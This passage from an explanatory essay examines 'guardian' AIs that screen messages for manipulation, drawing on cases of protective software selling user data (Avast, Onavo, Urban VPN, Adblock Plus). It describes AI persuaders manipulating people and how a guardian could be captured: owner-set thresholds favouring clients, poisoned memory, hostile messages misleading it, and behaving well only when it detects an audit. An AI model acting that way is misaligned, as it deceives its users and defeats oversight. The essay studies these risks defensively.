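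Even if a message changes Ruth's mind, her guardian doesn't have to act on her new opinion. If it knows that a message will raise her confidence in a claim by 20 points whether or not the claim is true, it can ignore a 20-point rise when it acts for her. Christiano argues that an attacker who knows no more than the guardian can't push the guardian's best estimate in a predictable direction. He admits that nobody has defined the ideal reflection whose result the guardian is supposed to estimate, and that attackers may know things about other people that the guardian doesn't. Ruth would also still vote and choose her friends based on her new opinion.

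### Flagging messages that seem out of character

Dai tried to imagine how a screening system could catch his long attack, and suggested a filter that models the sender. Ruth's guardian could apply it to her brother in three steps:

1. It learns what he would naturally say if no AI had manipulated him.
2. When he writes to her, it estimates how likely he would have been to write that message.
3. If the message falls outside his normal range, or near its edge, the guardian flags it as possible evidence that someone's AI has turned him.

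Christiano said this wasn't what he had in mind, since he preferred to look at a message's effects. But the filter has the advantage of working without having to understand the argument. If Ruth's brother has complained about insurance for 20 years and suddenly praises a ten-year cover plan, her guardian can detect the change without any knowledge of boilers. The filter would do worse against an attacker who picks the best of five natural-sounding messages, because most of them would fall within the normal range.

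Dai himself pointed out a deeper problem. People also change their minds by thinking, or by talking with others whom no AI has manipulated. The filter has to predict those changes too, or it will treat every new idea as an attack, so it needs a theory of which changes are legitimate.

The comparison with an unmanipulated person also becomes harder over time. A later reply to Dai argues that in a society of people and AIs, it will get harder to work out what values people would have had without the AIs. After Ruth's brother has talked with AI systems every day for ten years, the guardian has no recent record of him without their influence.

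### How often the filter would be right

Suppose 1 message in 10,000 comes from a compromised sender, someone whose views an AI has manipulated. The filter catches 95% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For a million messages, the results are:

| Sender | Messages | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Not compromised | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

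Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, about 0.9%, are correct. If Ruth receives 50 messages a day, the filter will wrongly flag about one every two days, while a compromised sender will write to her about twice a year. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

The same arithmetic applies to scam detectors, but their false alarms mostly concern strangers. When a guardian AI raises a false alarm, it warns Ruth that someone she knows may no longer be thinking for himself. If she believes the warning, she may start to discount whatever he says, including his objection that he is fine.

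Her guardian could wait until the filter flags three messages in a row from the same person. With 1 sender in 10,000 compromised, about 99% of these triple flags would be correct if the filter's errors were independent, but they won't be. If her brother has read a good article and changed his mind about insurance, the filter may flag him every time he mentions it.

More data can't solve this. Suppose that in one year, 100 people out of 10,000 change their minds about something important for good reasons, and an AI manipulates one other person into changing theirs. A perfect detector of changed minds would flag all 101 people, only one of whom was manipulated. To do better, it would have to identify why each person changed their mind.

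### Tests for a legitimate change of mind

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that people's values are naturally changeable and that a change can be legitimate or illegitimate. AI systems should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. Legitimacy here depends on how a change happens. For example, Ruth might become a vegetarian after visiting a farm, or because an app has spent a year making her ashamed of eating meat. A guardian needs a test that separates these cases without depending on whether eating meat is wrong.

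**Would her earlier self endorse the change?** A guardian could ask this of an old model of Ruth, such as last year's version of her digital twin. The test would catch a sudden conversion to something she had always found repulsive. But it would also reject many of the best changes people make, such as giving up a prejudice, because the earlier self still has the prejudice. A fairer test would be whether her earlier self would approve of how she changed her mind.

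If the guardian kept updating its model of Ruth, a patient persuader could get past the test by shifting her views in small steps, as with a twin that learns continually. With a fixed model, the guardian would catch the persuader but might also hold Ruth to opinions she has outgrown.

**Does the new belief survive hearing the other side?** A belief that depends on missing facts should weaken when someone supplies them. But *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) points out that shared evidence can make rational people disagree more if they start with different background assumptions. Suppose Ruth and her brother both think there is a 50% chance that a type of boiler is safe, then read a council report saying it is. If Ruth believes such reports are right 80% of the time, she should raise her estimate to 80%. If her brother believes they are right only 20% of the time, he should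 lower his to 20%.

Freeborn and colleagues argue that effective persuasion in such cases requires people to agree on the assumptions they use to weigh evidence. They find support for this in 3,051 debates on r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. A manipulator could change Ruth's assumptions by spending months teaching her to distrust the council, without mentioning boilers. After that, hearing the council's side would only make her more worried, so the new belief would pass the test.

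**Does the belief survive time away from its source?** If Ruth stopped talking to an AI adviser for a month and lost interest in its ideas, that might suggest that her interest had depended on the adviser. But people also forget things they learned honestly. In the political experiments, the effects of both human and AI persuaders faded. A manipulated belief can also last because other people repeat it. If Ruth's brother and neighbours have all adopted it, she will keep hearing it from them after she stops using the adviser.

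**Do her instincts agree with her reasoning?** This check comes from a discussion of what Dai calls human safety problems. Dai suspects that human judgement, like an image classifier, works well only within a limited range of situations. An AI could therefore corrupt someone's values while sincerely trying to help. For instance, if Ruth asked it for the best moral arguments, it might find some that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

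One commenter regarded instinct as the safeguard, because people can feel that killing is wrong even when a grand theory implies they should do it. Dai objected that instincts developed under a narrow range of conditions and can't be trusted far outside them. He later suggested that people should check instinct and explicit reasoning against each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and he doubted that this check would protect people from a much stronger persuader, since cults and conspiracy theories already win people over despite it.

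Together, these tests might help a guardian decide when to ask Ruth what changed her mind, but they are too unreliable to justify cutting her off from her brother because his views have changed.

### How influence spreads between people

Dai's imagined attack does not stop with its first target, who goes on to persuade his friends. Suppose each person an AI has persuaded then convinces two others, so that the number of newly persuaded people doubles at every step. If 60% of people have a guardian, and guardians prevent 95% of these conversions, each persuaded person convinces an average of

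2 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.86

others, and the spread dies out. It does so whenever more than about 53% of people have guardians. As with vaccination, people without protection benefit from the protection of those around them.

But a sincere friend is much harder to screen than a scheming AI. If everyone had a guardian but guardians prevented only 30% of conversions between friends, each persuaded person would still convince 1.4 others, and the belief would keep spreading. The true figures are unknown. The political experiments measured changes only in the people who had talked with the AI, not how many others those people went on to convince.

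People without guardians may also know mostly each other, so a belief could keep spreading among them after it had died out elsewhere. Christiano expected people to vary in how carefully they protect themselves, and thought that the most easily manipulated would in some sense stop influencing the future during this period. He expected many to regain influence later, for example through states that still cared about their welfare. Losing influence would be a severe penalty for having poor software, and he did not explain who would decide when people could regain it.

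### How screening could end a shared conversation

People might start to censor themselves before any filter blocked them. Dai imagined changing his mind and wanting to tell Christiano. His own AI would warn him that the message would make Christiano's AI more suspicious and increase the risk of a block, now or later, and ask if he still wanted to send it. If enough people decided not to, the filters' predictions would shape moral progress more than people's own thinking did. A filter trained on letters written in 1850 would have flagged many of the first people to argue that women should vote.

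Retraining could make this worse. Suppose opinions on some question follow a bell curve, and a filter blocks the 5% furthest from the average. This reduces the standard deviation of the messages that get through by about 13%. If people adapt to the narrower range and the developer retrains the filter every year on what got through, the standard deviation halves in about five years. New experiences would widen the range of opinions, so the real effect could be smaller, but a filter trained only on approved messages will still tend to allow a narrower range over time.

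The filters might also become impossible to fix. People would have to discuss how to improve them, but someone proposing a change might be an attacker trying to weaken them. Dai feared that if the models weren't good enough early on, this mistrust could make the failure permanent.

The same mistrust could divide society into groups. A commenter on a later essay by Christiano expected that small, high-trust communities would still think well together but couldn't pass on what they learned, because outsiders couldn't tell their insights from manipulation. In the essay, Christiano suggests that groups might choose to separate for a long time, work out their views without interference, and then meet again. He admits this last step could be difficult, since either side might have decided by then to manipulate the other.

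Christiano was less troubled by a temporary freeze than Dai was, because he wanted to postpone difficult moral questions until the most dangerous period was over. Until then, people could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He worried more that people wouldn't wait, and would instead keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them from manipulation while they did.

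Dai doubted that people would recover so easily from bad ideas, especially if they asked their AIs to protect their current values from change. He guessed that humanity would lose more than half of the future's potential value through poor collective thinking. Christiano guessed that it would lose about 10% through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% through mistakes that are harder to avoid. Both guesses cover many causes besides screening.

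### How screening could protect one

Without screening, public conversation might fail sooner. Anyone who publishes an email address already receives more messages than they want to read, and AI systems can write far more. If Ruth couldn't tell which messages came from manipulators, her safest course would be to ignore everyone she didn't know. Dai considered cutting off all outside contact, even with other people, but thought this would badly damage a person's moral development. A guardian that could reliably describe a sender's aims would let Ruth listen to strangers she would otherwise have to ignore.

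Christiano also questioned whether screening amounts to living in a bubble. People already avoid unregulated machines and rely on the law and the police to keep dangerous ones away, yet few feel cut off from the physical world. The comparison works well for crude attacks but less well for ideas, because someone who can do without a faulty machine may still need to hear an opinion that seems wrong at first.

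Ordinary conversation is not a very safe alternative either. Dai described being unable to talk people close to him out of their certainty that the 2020 American election was stolen. One had expressed fear for his life because he was going to get a COVID vaccine. Christiano saw little evidence that such setbacks become permanent.

Whether screening protects the conversation depends largely on what a guardian does with messages it flags as possible manipulation. If Ruth's guardian hides her brother's message, she loses both his argument and the chance to find out what happened to him. If it adds a note that his view of insurance has changed since March, she can ask him why. The note is accurate whether a manipulator or a good article changed his mind, so a false alarm does far less damage. Her guardian would still have to keep a record of his opinions, which he may not want.

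### Agreements between guardians

Once both senders and recipients have guardians, the guardians could settle some questions directly, for example by agreeing not to manipulate each other's principals. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers what might happen if even superintelligent systems can't make themselves safe from attack. The systems might exploit each other in a free-for-all, or hold back for fear of retaliation, as nuclear powers do. They might also all modify themselves to commit to not exploiting one another.

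Such a commitment would protect Ruth's guardian from other AIs and could be extended to the people they serve. But her guardian would need a way to verify that the others had made the change. The agreement also wouldn't cover her brother, who can't modify himself and may be passing on a manipulative argument in good faith.

Dai thought AI systems might become very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging in a way that each could verify. He expected the terms to reflect how much power each side had beforehand. He thought AIs with simple aims, or with users who believe their own values are simple, would have the advantage in a contest over people's values. An AI serving someone with complicated values and doubts has more to protect and a less definite goal to pursue. Ruth's willingness to change her mind could therefore weaken her guardian's bargaining position.

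Guardians might also trade access to the people they protect. Ruth's guardian could let a company's messages through in return for cheaper repairs, and she might never learn the terms. People without guardians would have no say in these deals, even though they could determine whether anyone read what those people wrote.

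## How protective software has been turned against its users

Makers of protective software have already sold outsiders access to their users, or information about them. People installed each of the products described here to keep certain companies out, but its maker gave some of those companies a way around that protection. None of these products judged whether a message was manipulative.

### An antivirus company that sold browsing histories

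Avast, best known for its antivirus programs, also offered browser extensions that it said would block "annoying tracking cookies that collect data on your browsing activities". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later took action against the company, alleging in its *Complaint* that the extensions tracked people more extensively than ordinary cookies could.

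From 2014 to January 2020, Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot sold browsing records to more than 100 customers, including advertisers, investment companies and data brokers. Many customers could see every page someone visited, with the exact time, the type of device and the city. Most of the data included an identifier that stayed the same for each browser, so buyers could follow one person from site to site. Omnicom, an advertising group, agreed to pay about $2 million a year for a record of every click by half of Jumpshot's users in six countries. The contract allowed Omnicom to match those users with other companies' records.

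Jumpshot earned tens of millions of dollars by selling the data of Avast's users. This included the data of customers who paid for premium versions of Avast's software, which Avast told them would remove ads.

Until 2018, Avast's privacy policy didn't mention selling browsing data. In 2015 its chief technology officer wrote on a company forum that Jumpshot's customers received only combined results from websites where Avast could observe at least 20 users. The FTC says the customers received records of individual browsers.

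Mozilla removed Avast's extensions from its Firefox store in December 2019, according to TechRadar's *FTC bans Avast from selling user data to ad agencies*. The FTC also demanded information from Avast, which then announced on 30 January 2020 that it would close Jumpshot. By then, Jumpshot held more than eight petabytes of browsing data and had never deleted any.

Avast settled the case in 2024. According to the FTC, it agreed to pay $16.5 million, delete the data it had given Jumpshot, notify the affected users, and stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising. The FTC later sent 103,152 payments totalling nearly $15.3 million, or about $148 each. They went to people who had bought Avast's antivirus software, although the free version had collected data too.

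### A privacy app that supplied data to Facebook

Onavo Protect was a free virtual private network (VPN), a service that encrypts a phone's internet traffic and sends it through the provider's servers. Its Apple App Store listing promised that it "Helps Keep You and Your Data Safe". Facebook had bought its developer in 2013, according to *$20m penalty for Meta companies for conduct liable to mislead consumers*, a statement from Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC.

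The app recorded which other apps people had on their phones, how long they spent in each, and the address of every webpage they visited. Facebook, now called Meta, used anonymised statistics from this data for advertising, product development and commercial strategy. If someone also had a Facebook account, Meta could combine the app's data with their account data. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms Inc* (2023), Justice Abraham quotes internal documents describing the app as "a business intelligence tool" that let the company know "nearly everything [users] are doing on their mobile device".

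The company did disclose that it used the data for other purposes, but few users were likely to find out. Users saw a link to the terms of service only after downloading the app. The terms were 12 pages long and didn't mention that Meta would get the data. To learn that, users had to follow another link to a 10-page privacy policy.

The regulator sued in December 2020, more than a year and a half after the service had closed. Two Meta subsidiaries admitted that the app store listings were likely to mislead people, and in July 2023 Abraham ordered them to pay A$10 million each. Together, the penalties came to about A$74 for each of the app's 271,220 installs in Australia. The court dismissed the case against Meta itself. Both sides agreed that the subsidiaries hadn't misled people deliberately, and Abraham noted there was no evidence that senior managers took part.

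### An ad blocker that charges advertisers

Adblock Plus is a free browser extension that hides advertisements. In 2011 it introduced Acceptable Ads, a list of less intrusive ads that it shows unless users turn the list off. Its founder, Wladimir Palant, explained his reasons in MIT Technology Review's *The Ad Blocking Kingpin Reshaping the Web as He Prefers It* (2015). Many websites depend on advertising, and his company, Eyeo, had to pay the people who judged which ads were acceptable. He had considered small donations before deciding to charge large companies.

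The programme was public from the start, but the payments drew attention when the German site Horizont reported that Google was among those paying. Horizont didn't know how much Google paid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Among Others, May Have Paid off Adblock Plus*. Eyeo later refused to tell Business Insider what companies like Google were paying.

In December 2015 Eyeo published the terms of its Acceptable Ads programme (The Next Web, 2015). Companies that gained more than 10 million ad views from the programme paid Eyeo 30% of the extra revenue. The programme's site says that nobody can pay to avoid the criteria and that about 90% of participants pay nothing. Even so, Eyeo earns more when its users see more advertisements, so it has a reason to keep the criteria loose and leave the programme on by default.

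Some users left, including one who wrote on the company's blog that he had paid for the software and dropped it once Eyeo put money ahead of blocking ads. In the same discussion, a spokesman for Adblock Plus (2016) told another critic that users could opt out at any time and that there were about 200 other ad blockers. The business survived the criticism. Eyeo's *Guide to Ad Filtering* (2026) counts 400 million users of software that lets some ads through. It also cites the company's own 2023 research, in which 58% of such users were open to unobtrusive ads or neutral about them, and 20% strongly disliked all ads. Because the 58% includes neutral users, it doesn't show how many agreed to see ads.

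### An "AI protection" feature from a company that sold chats

Urban VPN Proxy, a browser extension with more than six million users on Chrome, advertised an "AI protection" feature that warns people before they send personal details to a chatbot. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that the extension was also copying users' entire conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other chatbots, even when the VPN and the warnings were off. Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the same publisher, which brought the total to more than eight million users.

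Most of these users had never chosen such a product, because the copying began with an update on 9 July 2025 that browsers installed automatically. New users saw a notice saying the extension processed AI chats for their protection. The privacy policy said the company also disclosed the chats for marketing analysis, while the Chrome Web Store listing said it didn't sell data to third parties outside approved uses.

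Koi sells software for finding such extensions, so it has an interest in alarming people, but the extension's privacy policy supports its main claim. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) quotes a passage from the policy saying that BIScience, an advertising data firm that owns the extension's publisher, used raw browsing data to produce insights for business partners. A researcher had already accused BIScience in January 2025 of collecting browsing histories under misleading privacy policies. The extension later disappeared from Chrome's store, but it was still available for Microsoft's Edge browser when Malwarebytes published *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy*.

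### Secret betrayal and disclosed conflicts of interest

| Product | What users wanted | Who gained | What the maker disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avast | Protection from viruses and tracking | Avast and the buyers of its data | Almost nothing at first, then false assurances |
| Onavo Protect | A private connection | Facebook | Other uses of the data, in a privacy policy |
| Urban VPN | A private connection | BIScience and its partners | Marketing use, in a privacy policy; the store listing suggested otherwise |
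| Adblock Plus | Fewer advertisements | Eyeo, websites and advertisers | The programme and its fees, but not individual contracts |

If the FTC is right, Avast secretly betrayed its users. Eyeo openly disclosed its conflict of interest. Onavo and Urban VPN fall in between, because their makers disclosed the facts where hardly anyone would look.

Users' ability to refuse matters as much as disclosure. Adblock Plus users could turn off the paid exceptions and keep the protection, but Urban VPN users could stop the copying only by removing the extension.

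Disclosure protects the user of a guardian less than it protects the user of an ad blocker. An Adblock Plus user can see every advertisement that gets past the blocker and decide whether it is as harmless as Eyeo says. Suppose Ruth accepts a free guardian that openly takes money from insurers to let "acceptable" sales messages through. She can see those messages too, but she got a guardian because she doesn't trust herself to tell which messages are manipulating her.

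### How someone could capture a guardian

These cases show that a company can capture protective software through its owner, its funding or the data it holds. A guardian would also be vulnerable through its model's supplier, its memory and the messages it reads.

Suppose the repair company buys the firm that makes Ruth's guardian. If the guardian normally holds back messages it considers at least 60% likely to be manipulative, the new owner could raise the threshold to 80% for its own messages, and the guardian wouldn't have to lie to her. As with Urban VPN, the change could arrive in an automatic update, long after Ruth had decided to trust the product.

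A guardian's funding can turn it against its users even if its owner stays the same. If Ruth pays £3 a month and an insurer offers the guardian's maker £50 for every customer who reads its sales pitch, the maker earns more from one reading than from a year of her subscription. Gwern thinks the owners of ordinary chatbots already face this pressure to make money from users through advertising and subscriptions. Charging users more would reduce the temptation, but Avast sold the data of paying customers too.

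A guardian's data would reveal more than a browsing history. It would include the arguments that have changed Ruth's mind, the warnings she ignored and the times of day when she gives in. In the experiments described earlier, personal details made AI only slightly more persuasive, but those experiments used just a few facts about each participant. A guardian would have years of one person's reactions.

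A small company might also rent its guardian's model from the firm that supplies the repair company's chatbot, and that firm could train the model to be lenient towards its own products. Nobody seems to have documented such a case, and using the same model on both sides doesn't necessarily make the guardian ineffective. Wardens that ran on the adversary's own model worked well in the simulations, but nobody had trained them to favour the adversary, as a supplier with a commercial interest might.

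In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes between read attacks, which steal a person's data, and write attacks, which add to it or change it. A write attack would corrupt the guardian's memory. If someone inserted a note saying that Ruth likes long contracts, the guardian could sign her up for the ten-year plan while trying to serve her well. Mistakes in the data can have the same effect without an attacker. Schneier says today's assistants work from incomplete and inaccurate information and can't distinguish who people are from who they used to be.

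Finally, a guardian has to read the messages it protects Ruth from, and those messages can mislead it too. Even with an honest maker, clean funding and an accurate memory, it could still pass on the persuader's message as sound advice. Gwern hopes that a twin's fixed identity would make this much harder, but nobody has tested that.

### Why capture would be harder to notice than spyware

When people learned that Avast had sold their data, they could judge the news for themselves and remove the software. If Ruth's guardian were captured, it could withhold a similar story about itself, or add a note saying that a competitor was behind it. She would need to be sceptical to notice that something was wrong, and she relies on the guardian for much of that scepticism.

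Ruth would also have less to notice. If the guardian withholds a warning, the conversation looks honest to her, and she never sees the messages that a filter removes. Suppose the guardian favours a paying client in one of every 200 decisions, and Ruth checks ten decisions a month. She has about a 5% chance of finding a bad one in any month, and she would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, since every guardian makes some.

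How much harm a compromised guardian can do depends on its permissions. If Ruth's guardian can only warn her, she still reads every message and keeps some ability to disagree with the guardian. If a twin screens her messages and answers them for her, she has almost nothing to check its judgement against.

### Remedies and the routes they cover

Nobody has tested remedies on captured guardians, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases above and the arguments below.

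| Remedy | Owner | Funding | Data | Shared supplier | Memory | Hostile content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data store | Some | Little | Some | Some | Strong | Little |
| Duty of loyalty | Some | Strong | Some | Some | Little | Little |
| Outside audit | Some | Some | Strong | Some | Some | Some |
| Second guardian from another supplier | Strong | Some | Makes it worse | Strong | Some | Some |
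| Local or attested computing | Some | Little | Strong | Some | Some | Little |
| Right to switch | Some | Some | Little | Some | Little | Little |

### Keeping personal data apart from the model

Schneier proposes that people keep their data in a store that is separate from any AI system. Ruth's guardian would request what it needed from the store instead of keeping its own record. He sets six requirements:

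1. The store can take in data from many sources, including emails, purchases and conclusions that other systems have drawn about her.
2. Many different AI models can use it.
3. It can prove to others, such as a bank considering a loan, that the data is accurate.
4. Ruth decides who sees which parts, can withdraw permission, and can check who has looked.
5. It resists both read attacks and write attacks.
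6. People can use it without security training.

Schneier argues that building AI and protecting data take different skills, so separating them would let each improve independently. He works on such a system at the company Inrupt, which gives him a commercial interest in the idea.

The store would help most against a corrupted memory. If each entry showed who had written it and when, Ruth could find the false note about long contracts and delete it. The proof can show that Ruth wrote something and that nobody has altered it since, but not that she still believes it or that nobody talked her into it.

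A user would have some protection against the sale of her data. She could refuse to let the guardian see her medical history, for example. But withdrawing permission wouldn't erase the copies the guardian had already made, and a single store of everything about her would attract thieves.

Schneier also expects that AI won't easily manipulate people who can see and correct the data it uses about them. This seems too optimistic, because Ruth could control all of that data about herself and still be misled by a one-sided list of boiler failures.

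The design also fits awkwardly with a digital twin, because the twin's knowledge of Ruth is spread through its weights and there is no single entry to correct. Schneier would allow the store to hold the weights of a personal model. But another company's model generally couldn't use them, so Ruth would also need the original record of what she had written if she wanted to switch suppliers.

### A legal duty of loyalty

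Trustees and lawyers must put their clients' interests before their own, and a law could require the same of companies that run guardians. It could forbid them from taking money from anyone whose messages they screen, which would deal with the funding problem directly.

A duty of loyalty would go further than the law that the Australian court applied to Onavo, because a company couldn't excuse betraying its users by disclosing it. The two subsidiaries broke the Australian law by failing to tell people clearly enough what they did with the data. The same data collection might have been legal with a prominent notice in the app stores.

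Enforcement is the main weakness. The FTC's settlement with Avast came ten years after the sales began, and the $16.5 million was probably less than Jumpshot had taken in. Suppose a company expects to earn £10 million by betraying its users and thinks a regulator has a one-in-four chance of catching it. The penalty would have to exceed £40 million to make the betrayal unprofitable. Abraham similarly wrote that a penalty mustn't seem like an acceptable cost of doing business.

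People would also disagree about what loyalty requires. Eyeo argues that acceptable ads keep websites free, which its users want too. A company's directors also have obligations to its shareholders, which may conflict with its duty to users. A duty of loyalty binds only the guardian's makers and suppliers. It could require them to take reasonable care against outsiders, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster from misleading the model.

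Gwern would rely on the company's structure instead. He wants it to be a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one. The founders would keep most of the votes and raise little outside money, making a hostile takeover difficult. But users would depend on a few founders whom they can't dismiss and who might sell the company.

### Outside audits

Outsiders caught Urban VPN because software that sends data away leaves traces an expert can find. Audits should therefore work well against the sale of data. Auditors could also look for false entries in a guardian's memory and test whether known tricks mislead it.

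Favouritism is harder to detect, but an auditor could test the guardian with pairs of messages that differ only in the company's name. If the guardian favours its client in one case out of 200, an auditor who tries 100 pairs has about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 pairs, the chance is over 99%. The auditor would still have to show that the guardian makes such errors more often for one company than for others.

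A single inspection isn't enough. Google says its staff review every extension before giving it a "Featured" badge, but Urban VPN had the badge while it was copying chats. Auditors would need to repeat their tests after every update. This is especially difficult with a guardian that learns from its user, because it changes daily and Ruth's copy differs from everyone else's. A company could also build a guardian that behaves well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen did with the software in its diesel cars.

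Audits of guardian AIs also need funding, which can create conflicts of interest. An auditor who depends on the guardian's maker for income has a reason to be lenient, and one who sells security products has a reason to exaggerate the risks.

### Guardians from different suppliers

Ruth could have two guardians from unrelated companies and look more closely whenever they disagree. A company that had bought one would still have to get past the other. If each misses 10% of manipulative messages and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both.

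But two guardians' mistakes probably won't be independent. Suppose 5% of manipulative messages would fool any current model, and each guardian independently misses another 5%. About 5.3% would still get past both. Two brands may even rent the same underlying model, in which case Ruth would gain very little by paying for the second. To choose sensibly, she would need suppliers to say whose model they use.

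The second guardian also adds false alarms. If each guardian independently flags 5% of honest messages by mistake, Ruth will get a warning about nearly 10% of them. Two companies would also now hold her most private data, and either could sell or lose it. She could limit that risk by giving the second guardian the messages but no record of her past.

### Local and attested computing

If a guardian runs entirely on Ruth's own device and can't send anything out, its maker has no data to sell. Running on her device isn't enough by itself. Avast's programs, Onavo Protect and Urban VPN all ran on their users' own computers or phones, and their makers still collected the users' data.

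Gwern calls local models a dangerous temptation for anyone designing a guardian. He thinks most people who argue for them start from a love of local models and treat the user's time as worthless, and he quotes the security engineer Moxie Marlinspike's view that people will never want to run their own servers. A thief or a relative can get at a home computer, the power or internet may fail, and the house may burn down. He does see a legal advantage in the US, where data kept at home has some constitutional protection that people largely lose when they hand it to an ordinary cloud company.

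These objections are convincing for a twin that runs all day and keeps retraining itself. They are much weaker for a guardian that only warns, because one of the better wardens in the simulations was small enough to run on a laptop, and phones already run scam detectors without any work from their owners.

The rented server that Gwern prefers for a twin would use attestation, in which the hardware produces a cryptographic proof of what software it is running. Ruth's phone could check the proof before connecting, so the owner couldn't secretly swap in another version of the guardian. Encryption would also make it harder for outsiders to read or alter her record.

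Attestation shows that the software is the version Ruth expects, but not that this version is loyal. Someone would have to examine it to establish that, and nobody can yet read a model's loyalties from its weights. Ruth would also have to trust the hardware's maker. Neither local nor attested computing changes who pays for the guardian, and a manipulative message can mislead a model wherever it runs.

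### The right to switch

People who disliked Acceptable Ads could install another blocker in a few minutes. Leaving a guardian would be harder, because a new one would start without the old one's record of Ruth. A legal right to take that record with her would help, and keeping it in a separate data store would make the move easier. But if someone has corrupted the record, the corruption will move with it. The old company may also keep its copies unless the law requires it to delete them.

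A right to switch helps only users who see a reason to switch, and a captured guardian could hide reviews of its competitors or describe the transfer as a scam. Ruth would need a channel that the guardian doesn't control, such as a yearly letter from a regulator listing the alternatives. The law could also require companies to tell users about a new owner or source of income, and to ask for their consent again before anything changes. If Urban VPN had clearly asked its users for consent in this way in July 2025, many would probably have left.

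Easy switching creates a risk, because a persuader could talk Ruth into choosing a guardian he controls. If the old guardian kept working alongside the new one for a week, it would have time to object. But if the old one is already captured, it will object to an honest replacement, so Ruth should be able to overrule it with the help of someone she trusts. She will also have fewer guardians to choose from if large platforms block the ones they don't like.

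These remedies are all weak against hostile content, which can mislead even a guardian with an honest maker. The most practical protection may be to limit what the guardian can read and do. If the repair company's chatbot can send only a price, a duration and a cancellation fee, the guardian will read little persuasive text. Separate software can also stop the guardian from spending more than £300 or signing a contract longer than a year without asking Ruth. Then, even if the chatbot misleads the guardian, it can't sell Ruth the ten-year plan without her approval.
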